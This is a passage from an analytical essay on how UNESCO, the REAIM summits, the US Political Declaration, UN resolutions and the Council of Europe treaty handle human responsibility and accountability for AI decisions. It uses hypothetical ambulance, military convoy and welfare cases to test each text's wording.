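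The same paper links liability to control. People may not always be able to control a system, so a principle of human control depends on settling who bears the consequences. The staff added that this would require establishing the necessary and sufficient conditions for such control.

The adopted text does neither of these things. It uses "ethical and legal responsibility" in paragraph 35, "responsibility and accountability" in paragraph 36 and "ethical responsibility and liability" in paragraph 42, but defines none of these terms. It also doesn't define "limited contexts", so a city that ceded control of its ambulances only at night, or only for calls that the software rated as minor, could reasonably claim to be within the limit.

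On life-and-death decisions, UNESCO's members went further than the states in the weapons talks. Under the last sentence of paragraph 36, people should not, "as a rule", hand the decision itself to AI systems. Like the similar sentence in paragraph 26, this limits what people may automate, which principle (b) does not.

The two sentences do not quite agree. "As a rule" in paragraph 36 leaves room for exceptions, and some seem necessary. A car that brakes by itself when a child runs into the road makes a decision on which a life may depend, and it saves the child only because it doesn't wait for the driver. Paragraph 26 has no such qualification, so read literally, it would leave the final decision to brake to a human. A sensible government would apply the exception in paragraph 36 to paragraph 26 as well, or argue that humans made the decision earlier, when regulators approved the brakes.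 The second argument is risky because an army could use it to defend almost any autonomous weapon.

The Recommendation also does not define "final human determination", so a dispatcher who clicks "approve" on every ranking may satisfy it. Ingvild Bode warned about this kind of nominal oversight. Paragraph 26 does at least extend beyond deaths to other decisions that are hard to undo, such as a deportation or the demolition of a house. It also prohibits the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance.

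### How the wording changed between 2020 and 2021

The experts met online in the spring of 2020 and finished UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) on 15 May. A public consultation over the summer produced more than 50,000 comments. The experts revised the draft into UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 7 September, and 48 member states sent written comments on it. After two formal sessions, with some 40 hours of consultations in between, government delegates agreed on UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) on 25 June. In the five paragraphs, this draft differs from the adopted text only in trivial edits, such as "its" for "their", so the last column of the table covers both.

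| Adopted paragraph | May 2020 | September 2020 | June and November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | Nothing on life-and-death decisions | Final human determination for life-and-death decisions | The same, and also for effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse |
| 35 | "It should always be possible" to attribute responsibility to a person or existing legal entity | "It must always be possible" | "Member States should ensure" that it is possible, including in cases of remedy |
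| 36 | People may "have to share control"; AI should assist them but "never" replace their ultimate responsibility | People may "have to rely on" AI, which "can never replace" their responsibility and accountability | People may "choose to rely on" AI; as a rule they should not cede life-and-death decisions |
| 42 | Responsibility and liability lie with AI actors | The same, but "ethical responsibility" | AI actors answer "corresponding to their role" |
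| 68 | Responsibility "should not be delegated to an AI system"; no legal personality for AI | No mention of delegation; "ultimate" responsibility lies with persons; no legal personality | The same, but states introduce liability frameworks only "where necessary" |

The experts themselves made the most important change to paragraph 36, between May and September 2020. The May version said that people *should* research, design and use AI systems to assist humans, and never to replace ultimate human responsibility. An engineer could break that rule, for instance by building a system that kept no record of who had approved what. By September the text stated that an AI system *can* never replace human responsibility, which nobody can break because it is a claim about what is possible rather than a design duty.

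The adopted text kept part of the design duty. Under paragraph 43, both technical and institutional designs should ensure that people can audit AI systems and trace their workings. In the ambulance case, this would mean keeping the rankings, the data behind them and a record of who approved each one. The paragraph gets less attention than the sentence about ultimate responsibility, but it would probably help the family more.

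In May 2020 the experts' text also included a phrase, close to the weapons clause, saying that nobody should delegate responsibility to an AI system. They had removed it by September, and the published drafts include no reason. They may have worried that "delegated" would confuse readers, since people often delegate tasks to software and the experts wanted to allow that. This would not settle whether they knew the phrase from the weapons talks.

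In paragraph 35 the verb changed from "should" to "must" and back to "should". The last change weakened the verb but gave the task to governments, whereas "It must always be possible" left open who had to make it possible.

Other edits made AI systems sound less like agents. In May 2020 the experts wanted governments to attribute accountability for "the decisions and behaviour of AI systems". In September this became their "outcomes and behaviour", and by June 2021 it was "the outcomes and the functioning". Between September and June, "functioning" also replaced "behaviour" in paragraphs 40 and 52, on explaining and monitoring algorithms. Because "functioning" suggests a device, such as a brake, rather than an agent, such as a driver, the new word is less useful to a company that wants to present its product as having acted on its own.

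Some changes outside the five paragraphs affect victims. In the May version, states were to ensure that authorities could investigate, punish and redress harm to "users". The experts dropped "punished" in September, and "users" was removed in the later negotiating text. Removing "users" matters in the ambulance case because the dead man had never used the software. The wording on companies also became weaker. In September 2020, states were to ensure that all stakeholders, "including private sector companies", assumed their responsibilities. In the final preamble, states are to engage businesses so that they "play their respective roles". The final text also omits the experts' paragraph on states developing an international legal framework for cooperation on AI.

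UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records the reservations that governments asked to have noted. It lists none on paragraphs 26, 35, 36 or 42, but it does list one from Japan on paragraph 68. Some governments may still have been dissatisfied with the first four, since delegates worked through more than 300 amendments and the rapporteur described only some of the arguments. But Russia and Iran recorded objections to several other paragraphs and evidently saw no need to object to these four.

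### The dispute over legal personality

According to the rapporteur, there was a "strong consensus" for keeping the sentence against legal personality, in order to uphold human oversight. Japan argued that states should leave the subject open because there was no international consensus on it and the question might become relevant later.

The sentence reads like a reply to the European proposal for "electronic persons". The full European Parliament took up its committee's idea in a February 2017 resolution on civil law and robotics, which asked the European Commission to consider electronic personality as one of several options, including compulsory insurance and compensation funds.

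A robot would not need a mind to be a legal person. Companies are legal persons without minds, and UNESCO's background paper mentions that New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal entity in 2017, with rights, powers and obligations. Legal personhood for robots would be a practical answer to the problem of many hands. If a robot had money or insurance in its name, someone it injured could claim from it without first finding out which of several firms had made the mistake.

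In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics published an open letter against the proposal. They thought it overrated what robots could do, and argued that the company was a poor model because human beings direct and represent a company. Other critics feared that manufacturers would use electronic persons to avoid liability. A firm could put a small sum in the robot's name, sell the robot, and leave victims to claim against an empty account. There was also a moral objection. UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology had insisted in its 2017 report on robots that dignity belongs to human beings and not to machines, however human they look.

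The moral objection is the least convincing of these, since nobody thinks that a river or a company has human dignity because it can be sued. The worry about a liability shield is serious, but it applies to ordinary companies as well. The maker of the ambulance software could sell it through a subsidiary with almost no assets. The subsidiary is an "existing legal entity", so this would satisfy paragraphs 35 and 68, but the family would still get nothing. Lawmakers can deal with both cases by requiring insurance or minimum capital. A simpler argument against electronic personality is therefore that it is unnecessary, since a law that makes the owner or manufacturer insure the robot gives the victim the same money.

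The European Parliament came to share that view. In October 2020, a month after UNESCO's experts finished their second text, it adopted a resolution on AI liability in which it found no need to give AI systems legal personality. Some American states, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, have gone further and ruled it out by statute. As of 2026, the law still largely matches paragraph 68.

Lawyers have continued to debate legal personality for AI, though. In a July 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, raised it as one possible way to fill gaps in liability but did not propose it. Some scholars now argue that AI agents should be able to own property, make contracts and be sued, so that they would have something to lose. Unlike the 2017 argument, which was mostly about paying victims, this one depends on whether AI systems would change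 their conduct to protect what they owned, which nobody has settled.

Japan's caution therefore looks reasonable, though it did not weaken the sentence. Paragraph 68 asks legislatures to keep refusing machines legal personality, with no exception or expiry date, but a government that later granted it would not be breaking a treaty.

### What the text requires of governments

The background paper explains that in a UNESCO recommendation, the General Conference sets out principles and norms and invites member states to apply them through their own laws. A recommendation is not a treaty, and states do not ratify it. The family of the dead caller therefore could not base a lawsuit on the Recommendation. They would need a national statute or precedent, which the Recommendation might at best have encouraged.

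Russia proposed adding that states apply the text "on a voluntary basis". Several delegations thought that was already obvious, but UNESCO's rapporteur records that they accepted the words by consensus. This concession made it easier to resist others. When delegates debated how firmly to address businesses, the consensus was against weakening the language much further, partly because "voluntary" now appeared in the preceding paragraph. Russia and Iran also asked for a reference to domestic legislation in a paragraph on open data, but a large majority refused because the text was non-binding anyway. The text's non-binding status may also partly explain its firm wording about responsibility, since states can more easily accept "never" and "always" in a document that no court will enforce.

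States do have to explain themselves to some extent. The background paper describes periodic reports, generally every four years, on what each government has done about a recommendation. A government that gave AI systems legal personality would face an awkward passage in its next report, and probably nothing worse. The staff had put the question "What if recommendations are not applied?" to the experts in 2020. The answer in the adopted text consists mostly of help. Under paragraph 49 UNESCO offers two tools:

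- A readiness assessment looks at a whole country, including its laws, infrastructure, schools and economy, and identifies what it lacks for putting the Recommendation into practice.
- An ethical impact assessment looks at a particular AI system and tries to predict its consequences, preferably before anyone uses it.

The second tool bears more directly on responsibility. Public authorities should first ask whether AI is appropriate for the task. If it is, they should work out which method is suitable and whether using it would violate human rights. Governments should prohibit any use that would. A city that did this honestly before buying the ambulance software would have had to decide who could overrule a ranking and how quickly. Both tools are optional, and UNESCO helps only "interested" states. Delegates added that word during the negotiations, but Russia still reserved its position because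 it wanted the assessments to be available only on request.

By UNESCO's own count, more than 60 countries had begun or completed a readiness assessment by 2025. That is a good number for a voluntary scheme, but a country can complete the assessment, learn that its courts have no clear rule on liability for AI, and do nothing about it.

The United States, home to several of the leading AI companies, was not a member of UNESCO in 2021 and attended the negotiations on the Recommendation as an observer. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again on 31 December 2026. Leaving will not end any legal obligation, because the Recommendation is not binding, but the American government will no longer be among those it addresses. American companies will still be AI actors under UNESCO's definition, and other governments can hold them responsible under national law when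 they sell in those countries.

The UN has also applied some of the wording to itself. In the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2020), a committee of UN organisations called the experts' first version "a solid foundation". In 2022 the board, which brings together the heads of those organisations, endorsed ten principles for their own use of AI, based largely on UNESCO's text. The principles change the rule against ceding life-and-death decisions from "should not" to "must not" and extend it to other decisions that affect fundamental human rights. They also call for arrangements that attribute responsibility for AI-based decisions to humans or legal entities, but they do not repeat the exact wording of UNESCO's clause about replacing ultimate human responsibility.

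Allowing a legal entity to bear responsibility creates a problem when that entity is a UN agency, because UN bodies generally have immunity from national courts. If a UN refugee agency's software wrongly cut off a family's food aid, the agency would be responsible, but the family would probably have to rely on the agency's own complaints procedure.

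## From weapons to all military AI: the Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

An army could argue that UNESCO's Recommendation does not apply to it, and principle (b) covers only decisions on the use of weapons. Most of the software that armies use fell outside both. Two initiatives that began in The Hague in February 2023 cover this software. The United States drafted the Political Declaration and invited other states to endorse it. The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, where states have endorsed three texts: the Call to Action in 2023, the Blueprint for Action in 2024 and the Pathways to Action in 2026. Only the Blueprint contains a full non-transfer clause.

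The declaration applies to "military AI capabilities". Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the term includes payroll, recruitment and promotions as well as weapons, intelligence analysis and systems that advise commanders. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, had helped to develop the declaration, but his co-author Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, had not. The REAIM Blueprint (2024) covers a similar range, from command and control to training and logistics. It singles out weapons, decision support in combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations for particular attention.

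Suppose an army's route-planning software sends a medical convoy down a mined road because nobody entered that week's mine reports, and six people die. Principle (b) does not apply because the army used no weapon. Under the Blueprint, however, humans are responsible for the effects of AI applications, including these deaths.

Decision support also raises a different problem from autonomous weapons. With an autonomous weapon, the worry is that no human chose the target. A decision support system analyses data and recommends an action, which a human accepts or rejects, so a human always formally makes the decision. The Dutch government launched an expert commission, the Global Commission on REAIM, to support the summits. Its *Responsible by Design* (2025) warns that commanders may follow a targeting suggestion without checking whether the attack is legal, and that a machine's first estimate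 of casualties can skew their later judgement even when new data contradict it. It adds that officers who rely on such tools for long enough may lose the ability to assess proportionality unaided. In these cases the officer remains responsible, even though the software's output has largely determined the decision.

### Accountability without the clause

The Political Declaration does not state that humans remain responsible for what AI does, or that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Its closest statement, in the opening paragraph, is that military use of AI "needs to be accountable", including through use in operations "within a responsible human chain of command and control".

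This sentence was already in the first version, which the U.S. Department of State published in February 2023. Few governments showed interest in that version, so American officials revised it to attract more support. They reduced twelve statements of best practice to ten measures and, as Bruun and colleagues recount, dropped a reference to nuclear command that some states thought legitimised nuclear weapons. They left the sentence on accountability unchanged in the *Political Declaration* relaunched in November 2023.

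The American sentence closely resembles principle (d), the companion principle on accountability from the weapons talks, but it is weaker in two ways. Principle (d) requires states to ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using a weapon, while the American sentence covers only use. It also says that the "use" must be accountable, without saying who must answer for it.

The chain of command fills part of this gap, because everyone in it has a superior who can demand an explanation and impose a punishment. A state that blamed its software for the convoy deaths would also have trouble reconciling this with the declaration, because software has no place in a *human* chain of command. The word "human" therefore partly makes up for the missing clause, but only for military operations. If an army's promotion software wrongly ended an officer's career, she could make little use of the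 sentence. The contractor that built the software is also outside the chain of command.

The ten measures are more useful. Applied to the convoy, they give investigators several standards for judging what people did:

- Relevant personnel should exercise "appropriate care" in developing, deploying and using AI. The clerk who should have entered the mine reports arguably did not.
- People who use or approve the use of a system should have enough training to understand its limits and resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The officer who approved the route should have known that the software was only as good as its mine data.
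- Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems with "high-consequence applications". They should have asked who would keep the data current, if route planning counts as high-consequence, a term that the drafters did not define.
- The army's own staff should be able to audit the data sources, design procedures and documentation. An investigator could then check what the developers had assumed about mine reports.

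Principle (b) contains no such standards. An army that followed these measures could probably identify who had failed more easily than one that merely affirmed that machines cannot be accountable.

The measures also have limits, some of which Steene and Jenks point out. Senior oversight applies to development and deployment but not to use, which other measures cover. The drafters intended the audit provision for a state's own defence personnel, not for outsiders. The families of the dead would therefore have to rely on whatever the army chose to tell them. The declaration has no measure on investigating or punishing anyone after a failure.

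### Why the United States preferred this form

The declaration is not legally binding, and Steene and Jenks stress that it does not add to or change existing legal obligations. The American government's stated goals included strong norms across the whole military, but also preserving states' right of self-defence and their ability to develop and use military AI. It described the declaration as the start of a process in which endorsing states would meet and compare their practices.

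This fitted the American position in the weapons talks. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law, explains that Washington opposed a binding treaty and preferred statements on how existing law applies. A non-binding text gives armed forces flexibility and implies that existing law is good enough. At the summit in The Hague, the American under secretary of state Bonnie Jenkins called the approach "responsible speed", meaning that the United States would pursue the benefits of military AI while keeping its use safe and lawful.

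The form also suited the United States because its military already did much of what the declaration recommends. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on unintended bias to a Defense Department principle. Their example of senior oversight is the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires senior officials to review most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The United States could therefore endorse the declaration without changing much at home, while other governments would move towards American practice.

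An official of Stop Killer Robots called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". A voluntary text could give governments an excuse to avoid a treaty, but the treaty under discussion concerned autonomous weapons and would not have covered route planning or software that recommends targets to a human.

None of this explains why the declaration has no non-transfer clause, since such a clause would not have bound anyone either. Steene and Jenks don't discuss its absence. The United States evidently did not object to the idea, since it joined the consensus on principle (b) in 2019 and endorsed the Blueprint in 2024. The most likely explanation is that the drafters worked from American policy documents, which treat responsibility as a duty of personnel and do not mention whether machines can bear it.

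### The American and NATO principles

The Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability. NATO followed in 2021 with principles that are substantially similar, according to the article for the American Society of International Law.

The American and NATO principles differ slightly on responsibility. Under the American principle, the department's personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. NATO also expects appropriate judgement and care, but then calls for clear human responsibility to ensure accountability. The American version is clearer about who is responsible, because it names the department's personnel, while NATO's does more to explain why responsibility has to be clear, which is so that someone can be held to account. Neither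 mentions transferring responsibility to machines.

The Political Declaration's measure on "appropriate care" echoes the first half of the Defense Department's principle but omits the second, under which personnel remain responsible. The omission matters when everyone has been careful. Suppose the clerk had entered every report and the officer knew the software well, but the convoy still hit a mine because of a fault that testing had missed. Both would have met the standard of care. Under the Defense Department's principle they would still be responsible for using the system, whatever that would mean in practice, but the declaration's measure does not address whether they would be.

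### What became of the declaration

By late October 2023 the State Department had not announced any endorsements by other governments. On 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. Later that month Vergun (2023) put the number at 47 in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, and by the end of 2024 it had reached 58.

The endorsing states first met in Washington in March 2024 and set up working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. According to Bruun and colleagues, the accountability group dealt with training personnel and giving them clear, auditable documentation. Both are worthwhile ways to prepare people to act well, but accountability usually also requires someone who can judge them afterwards and impose consequences, which the group doesn't seem to have addressed.

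Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that the meetings stopped when the Trump administration replaced the Biden administration in 2025. In January 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, published an AI strategy that mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle. The strategy calls for "hard-nosed realism" and accepts no limit on military AI beyond "any lawful use". The other endorsing states can still apply the ten measures at home, but they have lost the forum for refining them and the government that ran it.

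### The clause appears at REAIM

The REAIM texts are also non-binding. Unlike the Political Declaration, they address companies, universities and campaigners as well as governments.

The Call to Action, endorsed at the first REAIM summit in February 2023, notes that AI can shape decisions. Its endorsers agreed to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when using AI. They did not mention transferring responsibility to machines. This wording is better than the clause in one respect, because it treats human responsibility as something people can lose and have to work to keep. The endorsers seem to have understood how people could lose it, since they also mention unclear liability, the distributed nature of military decisions, and the limited time and capacity of people who oversee AI.

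The clause appeared the following year in paragraph 9(c) of the Blueprint, which says that humans remain responsible and accountable for "their use and effects of AI applications in the military domain", and that "responsibility and accountability can never be transferred to machines". This covers far more than the decisions on weapons addressed in principle (b). It also rules out transferring both responsibility and accountability, while principle (b) mentions only accountability.

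The wording is emphatic but requires no action. The Blueprint invites stakeholders to "acknowledge" a list of points, one of which is that humans "remain" responsible. An army could acknowledge that and keep no records. The rest of the list helps somewhat. Armies need to maintain appropriate human involvement, and relevant personnel should be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust" what their systems produce. Tracing an output is useful to an investigator. Asking for trust is stranger because people often trust machines too much, though the drafters presumably meant trust based on understanding. The endorsers committed only to further discussion of "clear accountability frameworks".

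The third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced the Pathways to turn these principles into practice. In paragraph 10, the Pathways invite all stakeholders to ensure that "States and individuals remain accountable for decisions, including both actions and omissions", throughout the life cycle of military AI. The paragraph adds that states and individuals, "rather than machines and algorithms", bear legal and ethical responsibility, and that stakeholders should avoid creating "accountability gaps".

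The four texts compare as follows:

| Text | Bearer | Object | Exclusion | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, February 2023 | Humans | Decisions when using AI | None | Endorsers "will work to ensure" it |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Nobody named, but use should be within a human chain of command | Military use of AI | None | Use "needs to be accountable" |
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | Humans | Use and effects of AI | Transfer of responsibility and accountability to machines | Stakeholders "acknowledge" it |
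| Pathways to Action, February 2026 | States and individuals | Decisions, including omissions, throughout the life cycle | Machines and algorithms as bearers of responsibility | Stakeholders "ensure" accountability and recognise who bears responsibility |

### From "humans" to "States and individuals"

Read strictly, the word "humans" excludes states. Adding states to the rule makes it easier to compensate victims, because a state has money and may be responsible under international law for what its forces do even if no single soldier is guilty.

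The Pathways also kept individuals in the sentence and used "and" where UNESCO's member states had used "or" in asking governments to make it possible to attribute responsibility to physical persons or existing legal entities. A defence ministry could pay the families of the dead and say that it had met UNESCO's standard, but under the Pathways it could not use its own accountability as a reason to leave individuals out of the inquiry.

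The Pathways also close another gap by mentioning omissions. In the convoy case, the decisive failure was that nobody entered the mine reports. This was hardly a decision, so a lawyer could argue that the Call to Action did not cover it, but the Pathways plainly do. Omissions are likely to matter more with AI than with simpler equipment, because a system that worked when the army bought it may become dangerous if nobody updates its data or notices that conditions have changed.

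But the new wording leaves out companies and armed groups. A supplier may know more about a system's faults than any officer who uses it. The wording covers the supplier's engineers as individuals, but not the company that set their deadlines and decided how much testing to pay for. The draft that the weapons talks had reached by December 2025 was more careful about armed groups, since it listed parties to armed conflict alongside states and individuals.

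Accountability under the Pathways must also be consistent with the "respective obligations under international law" of states and individuals. This works well enough for a war crime. But the clerk who neglected the mine reports broke no rule of international law, and her army probably owed its own medics nothing under the law of armed conflict when it chose their route. The wording supports two readings. If it limits accountability to international obligations, paragraph 10 may require nothing in the convoy case. If it means only that holding people to account must not conflict with those obligations, ordinary military discipline can provide the accountability.

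The Pathways also drop the word "effects". The Blueprint makes humans responsible for the effects of AI, apparently including effects that nobody could have foreseen, whereas the Pathways require investigators to find a decision or an omission. They might not find one if the army had tested and maintained its software properly and the convoy still hit a mine. The Pathways therefore promise less than the Blueprint, but they are easier to defend because the Blueprint offers no argument for holding people responsible for something they could neither foresee nor prevent.

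The phrase "can never" is also gone. "Rather than machines and algorithms" describes who bears responsibility now, and does not rule out a later change. The omission makes little practical difference, since no army expects its software to gain legal personality, but a campaigner would find the older sentence easier to quote.

The Pathways refer to "accountability gaps" in a way that both sides of an earlier dispute can accept. In 2019 governments in the weapons talks disagreed over whether autonomy could create such gaps. The Pathways put the term in quotation marks and ask stakeholders to avoid *creating* gaps. Governments that fear gaps can welcome the acknowledgement that they may arise, while those that think existing law leaves none can reply that gaps appear only when people organise their armies badly.

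### Making someone answer in practice

Most of the improvement in the Pathways is outside paragraph 10. The Pathways says armies should keep audit trails, report incidents, and build accountability into their doctrine, their rules of engagement and even the design of their software interfaces. It also encourages clear chains of command "to ensure individual responsibility", and suggests digital forensics and after-action reviews so that investigators can find out what happened.

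These steps largely match what Bo and colleagues at SIPRI recommended for autonomous weapons in 2022. The Pathways cover roles and traceability but, apart from a general call for training, include much less on what each person must know. An audit trail might show that an officer approved the convoy's route in four seconds, but a court would still need a rule for deciding whether that was too short.

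The drafters paid more attention than most to that officer's position. Under paragraph 12, decision support systems should support human judgement, not replace it, and the degree of human involvement should reflect training and fatigue. An exhausted officer who approves her two-hundredth route of the night could cite this paragraph in her defence, which gives her some protection against becoming what Madeleine Clare Elish called a moral crumple zone. But this part of the text is weakly worded, since stakeholders only "encourage" clear chains of command and "consider" measures such as forensics.

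The Global Commission had advised the summit on the same problem, in terms less favourable to the officer. Under one of its guiding principles, engineers must build military AI so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators". This is a stronger duty on engineers than anything in the Blueprint, because it reflects the fact that a badly designed system can leave nobody meaningfully in charge. But it places ultimate responsibility on operators, who often have the least influence over how a system works. Elsewhere, the commission also wanted states to adopt policies that guarantee human responsibility from a system's first concept to its retirement, which would include the people who design and buy it.

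The summit adopted the wider view. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, finds that the Pathways include two of the commission's five core recommendations, the one on human responsibility across the life cycle and another on law and ethics. The Pathways omit a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS thinks states were wary of the forum and the network because new institutions cost money.

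### Who endorsed the texts, and who did not

Support for the REAIM texts rose slightly in 2024 but fell sharply in 2026, when the provisions became more specific. At the first summit, 57 governments, including the United States and China, agreed to the Call to Action. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not, and Russia was not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine. The Blueprint was supported by 63 states, including the United States but not China, India or Israel. Of the 85 states that attended the third summit, 35 endorsed the Pathways on the day. RSIS counted 40 endorsements by late February 2026, and the later list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45. That list includes Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Pakistan, Türkiye and Ukraine, but not the United States, China, India or Israel.

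The evidence suggests that China and the United States did not object to keeping responsibility with humans. Both let principle (b) through in 2019, when either could have blocked it. The United States also endorsed the Blueprint, which has the firmest version of the clause. Neither country endorsed the Pathways, but seven months later, in September 2026, the expert group on autonomous weapons adopted its elements by consensus, including a non-transfer clause.

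According to Just Security, China objected mainly to the Blueprint's language on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Pathways contain no such language, but China still did not endorse them. Either China had other objections to the Blueprint as well, or it had new reasons by 2026.

For the United States, the change of government is the most obvious explanation. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration complained that too many international efforts promoted "burdensome" regulation, as Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, a student research project for the UN's disarmament research institute. Just Security expected the American delegation to take little part in the third summit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* reports that both the American and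 Chinese delegations were much smaller than in Seoul.

Several delegates told reporters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments see the need for limits on military AI but don't want to accept limits that their adversaries avoid. RSIS adds that the organisers had planned the summit for 2025, and that it lost momentum because of the delay. It rejects the theory that a rival UN process drew states away, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored that process too.

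The reason most relevant to responsibility came from Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute who advised on the summit. She said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. She didn't single out accountability, but audit trails, incident reports and after-action reviews are among the most concrete items in the Pathways, and they would make it possible to hold someone to account. Governments may be more willing to agree that machines are not responsible than to accept procedures for identifying the person who is.

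### The General Assembly resolutions

Shortly after the Seoul summit, the Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted their first resolution on 24 December 2024, with 159 states in favour and only Russia and North Korea against. Russia objected to unclear terms, to the risk of duplicating the weapons talks, and to what it saw as the views of an unrepresentative group of states.

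Bruun and colleagues consider the UN General Assembly's resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) close in spirit to the Blueprint, except that it omits weapons of mass destruction. It also omits the non-transfer clause and has no statement that humans remain responsible. In the preamble, the Assembly stresses that responsible use includes "human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence", and mentions safeguards that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force. Taken literally, "accountable artificial intelligence" is what the states in the weapons talks had said could not exist. The phrase surely refers to AI for which people are accountable, but the slip shows how easily "accountable" can end up describing the machine instead of the person when a text does not specify who is accountable.

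The sponsors were the two governments that had led the first summits, so they knew the clause. They may have left it out because the resolution mainly set up a process. Its operative paragraphs affirm that international law applies, encourage states to exchange views, and request a report on those views from the Secretary-General. The sponsors are less likely to have left the clause out because of opposition, since many states had already accepted it elsewhere.

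The second resolution, in 2025, provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva the following June. By then the United States had changed sides. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States and Russia voted against the resolution in committee that November. The Assembly nevertheless adopted it by 167 votes to 5, and the United Nations record lists Burundi, Israel and North Korea as the other opponents. American diplomats said they feared "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI and over American forces. This objection concerned the UN's role and does not show who the United States thinks should answer for military AI.

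The United States still takes some part in the discussion. Along with Russia, China, Britain and France, it funded a centre on AI, peace and security that the UN's disarmament research institute opened in the summer of 2026. According to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), the centre is drawing up voluntary guidelines for companies, whose design decisions determine whether a military system is reliable and whether an army can use it lawfully. The phrase "States and individuals" leaves out the companies themselves, but such guidelines could at least describe what suppliers ought to do.

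## From a statement to a treaty duty: the Council of Europe Framework Convention

Governments can ignore the UNESCO Recommendation, the Political Declaration and the REAIM texts without breaking any law. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty, so states that ratify it will have to comply once it enters into force. The organisation's ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024. Its member states negotiated the treaty with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Israel.

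No clause in the treaty says that responsibility cannot pass to machines. The nearest provision is Article 9. In the draft sent to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly in spring 2024 (*Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence*), it requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that ensure accountability and responsibility for "adverse impacts" on human rights, democracy or the rule of law from activities in an AI system's life cycle. It does not say that responsibility stays with humans.

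Suppose a national welfare agency buys fraud-detection software that wrongly flags a mother of two. The agency stops her payments, and she loses her flat. Under UNESCO's text, the agency could not claim that the software had taken over its ultimate responsibility. But if the agency lost the files, blamed nobody and closed the case, it would not be making that claim, so a non-transfer clause alone would not cover this conduct. Article 9 would, because it requires the state to ensure that somebody is accountable for what happened to her.

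Article 9 does not specify who must answer for harm. The explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) refers, in its commentary on Article 9, to the "individuals, organisations, or entities" responsible for activities in the life cycle. The report can help readers understand the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation of it. UNESCO's members had wanted states to be able to attribute responsibility to persons or *existing* legal entities, and had opposed legal personality for AI. Article 9 includes neither point. A state that gave its welfare software legal personality and an insurance fund could therefore try to argue that the software was an "entity" and had answered for the harm.

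The argument would be fairly weak. Article 9 concerns harm from *activities*, and the report's examples, such as collecting data, testing, supplying and monitoring a system, are things that people and organisations do. The drafters' comments on human dignity also warn against activities that "anthropomorphise artificial intelligence systems in a way which interferes with human dignity". Blaming the software for the eviction would arguably do that, but the warning is about dignity rather than liability. The drafters thus only discouraged what UNESCO's members had rejected outright. Japan, which had wanted UNESCO to leave the question open, also took part in these negotiations, though that does not show that it asked for this result.

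### How Article 9 should work in practice

According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, states need mechanisms that make the responsible people and organisations answerable. These may include courts, civil or criminal liability, specific obligations on a system's operators, and procedures for contesting official decisions. A state may create new mechanisms or keep the ones it has. For the mother, a tribunal that already hears benefit appeals might be enough if it can find out who did what.

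States therefore also need clear lines of responsibility, so that investigators can trace actions and decisions to specific people or entities. One official may have stopped the payments, a manager may have set the score at which the software flags a claimant, and the supplier may have trained the software on records from a single poor district. The drafters recognised that these people have different roles, but offered no method for dividing responsibility among them. UNESCO's phrase "corresponding to their role" does not provide one either.

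States should also ensure that those responsible for AI systems consider the risks and act to prevent them before any harm occurs. This is close to what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci called active responsibility, and to the design duty that principle (b) contains on a generous reading.

Article 9 does not require that anyone deserve blame. A state can comply by making the agency pay whether or not any official was careless, even for an accident nobody could have foreseen. It could also comply without any individual having to explain the eviction, since an organisation can answer for it. The REAIM summit's later phrase, "States and individuals", is stricter on this point.

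### Records, remedies and human oversight

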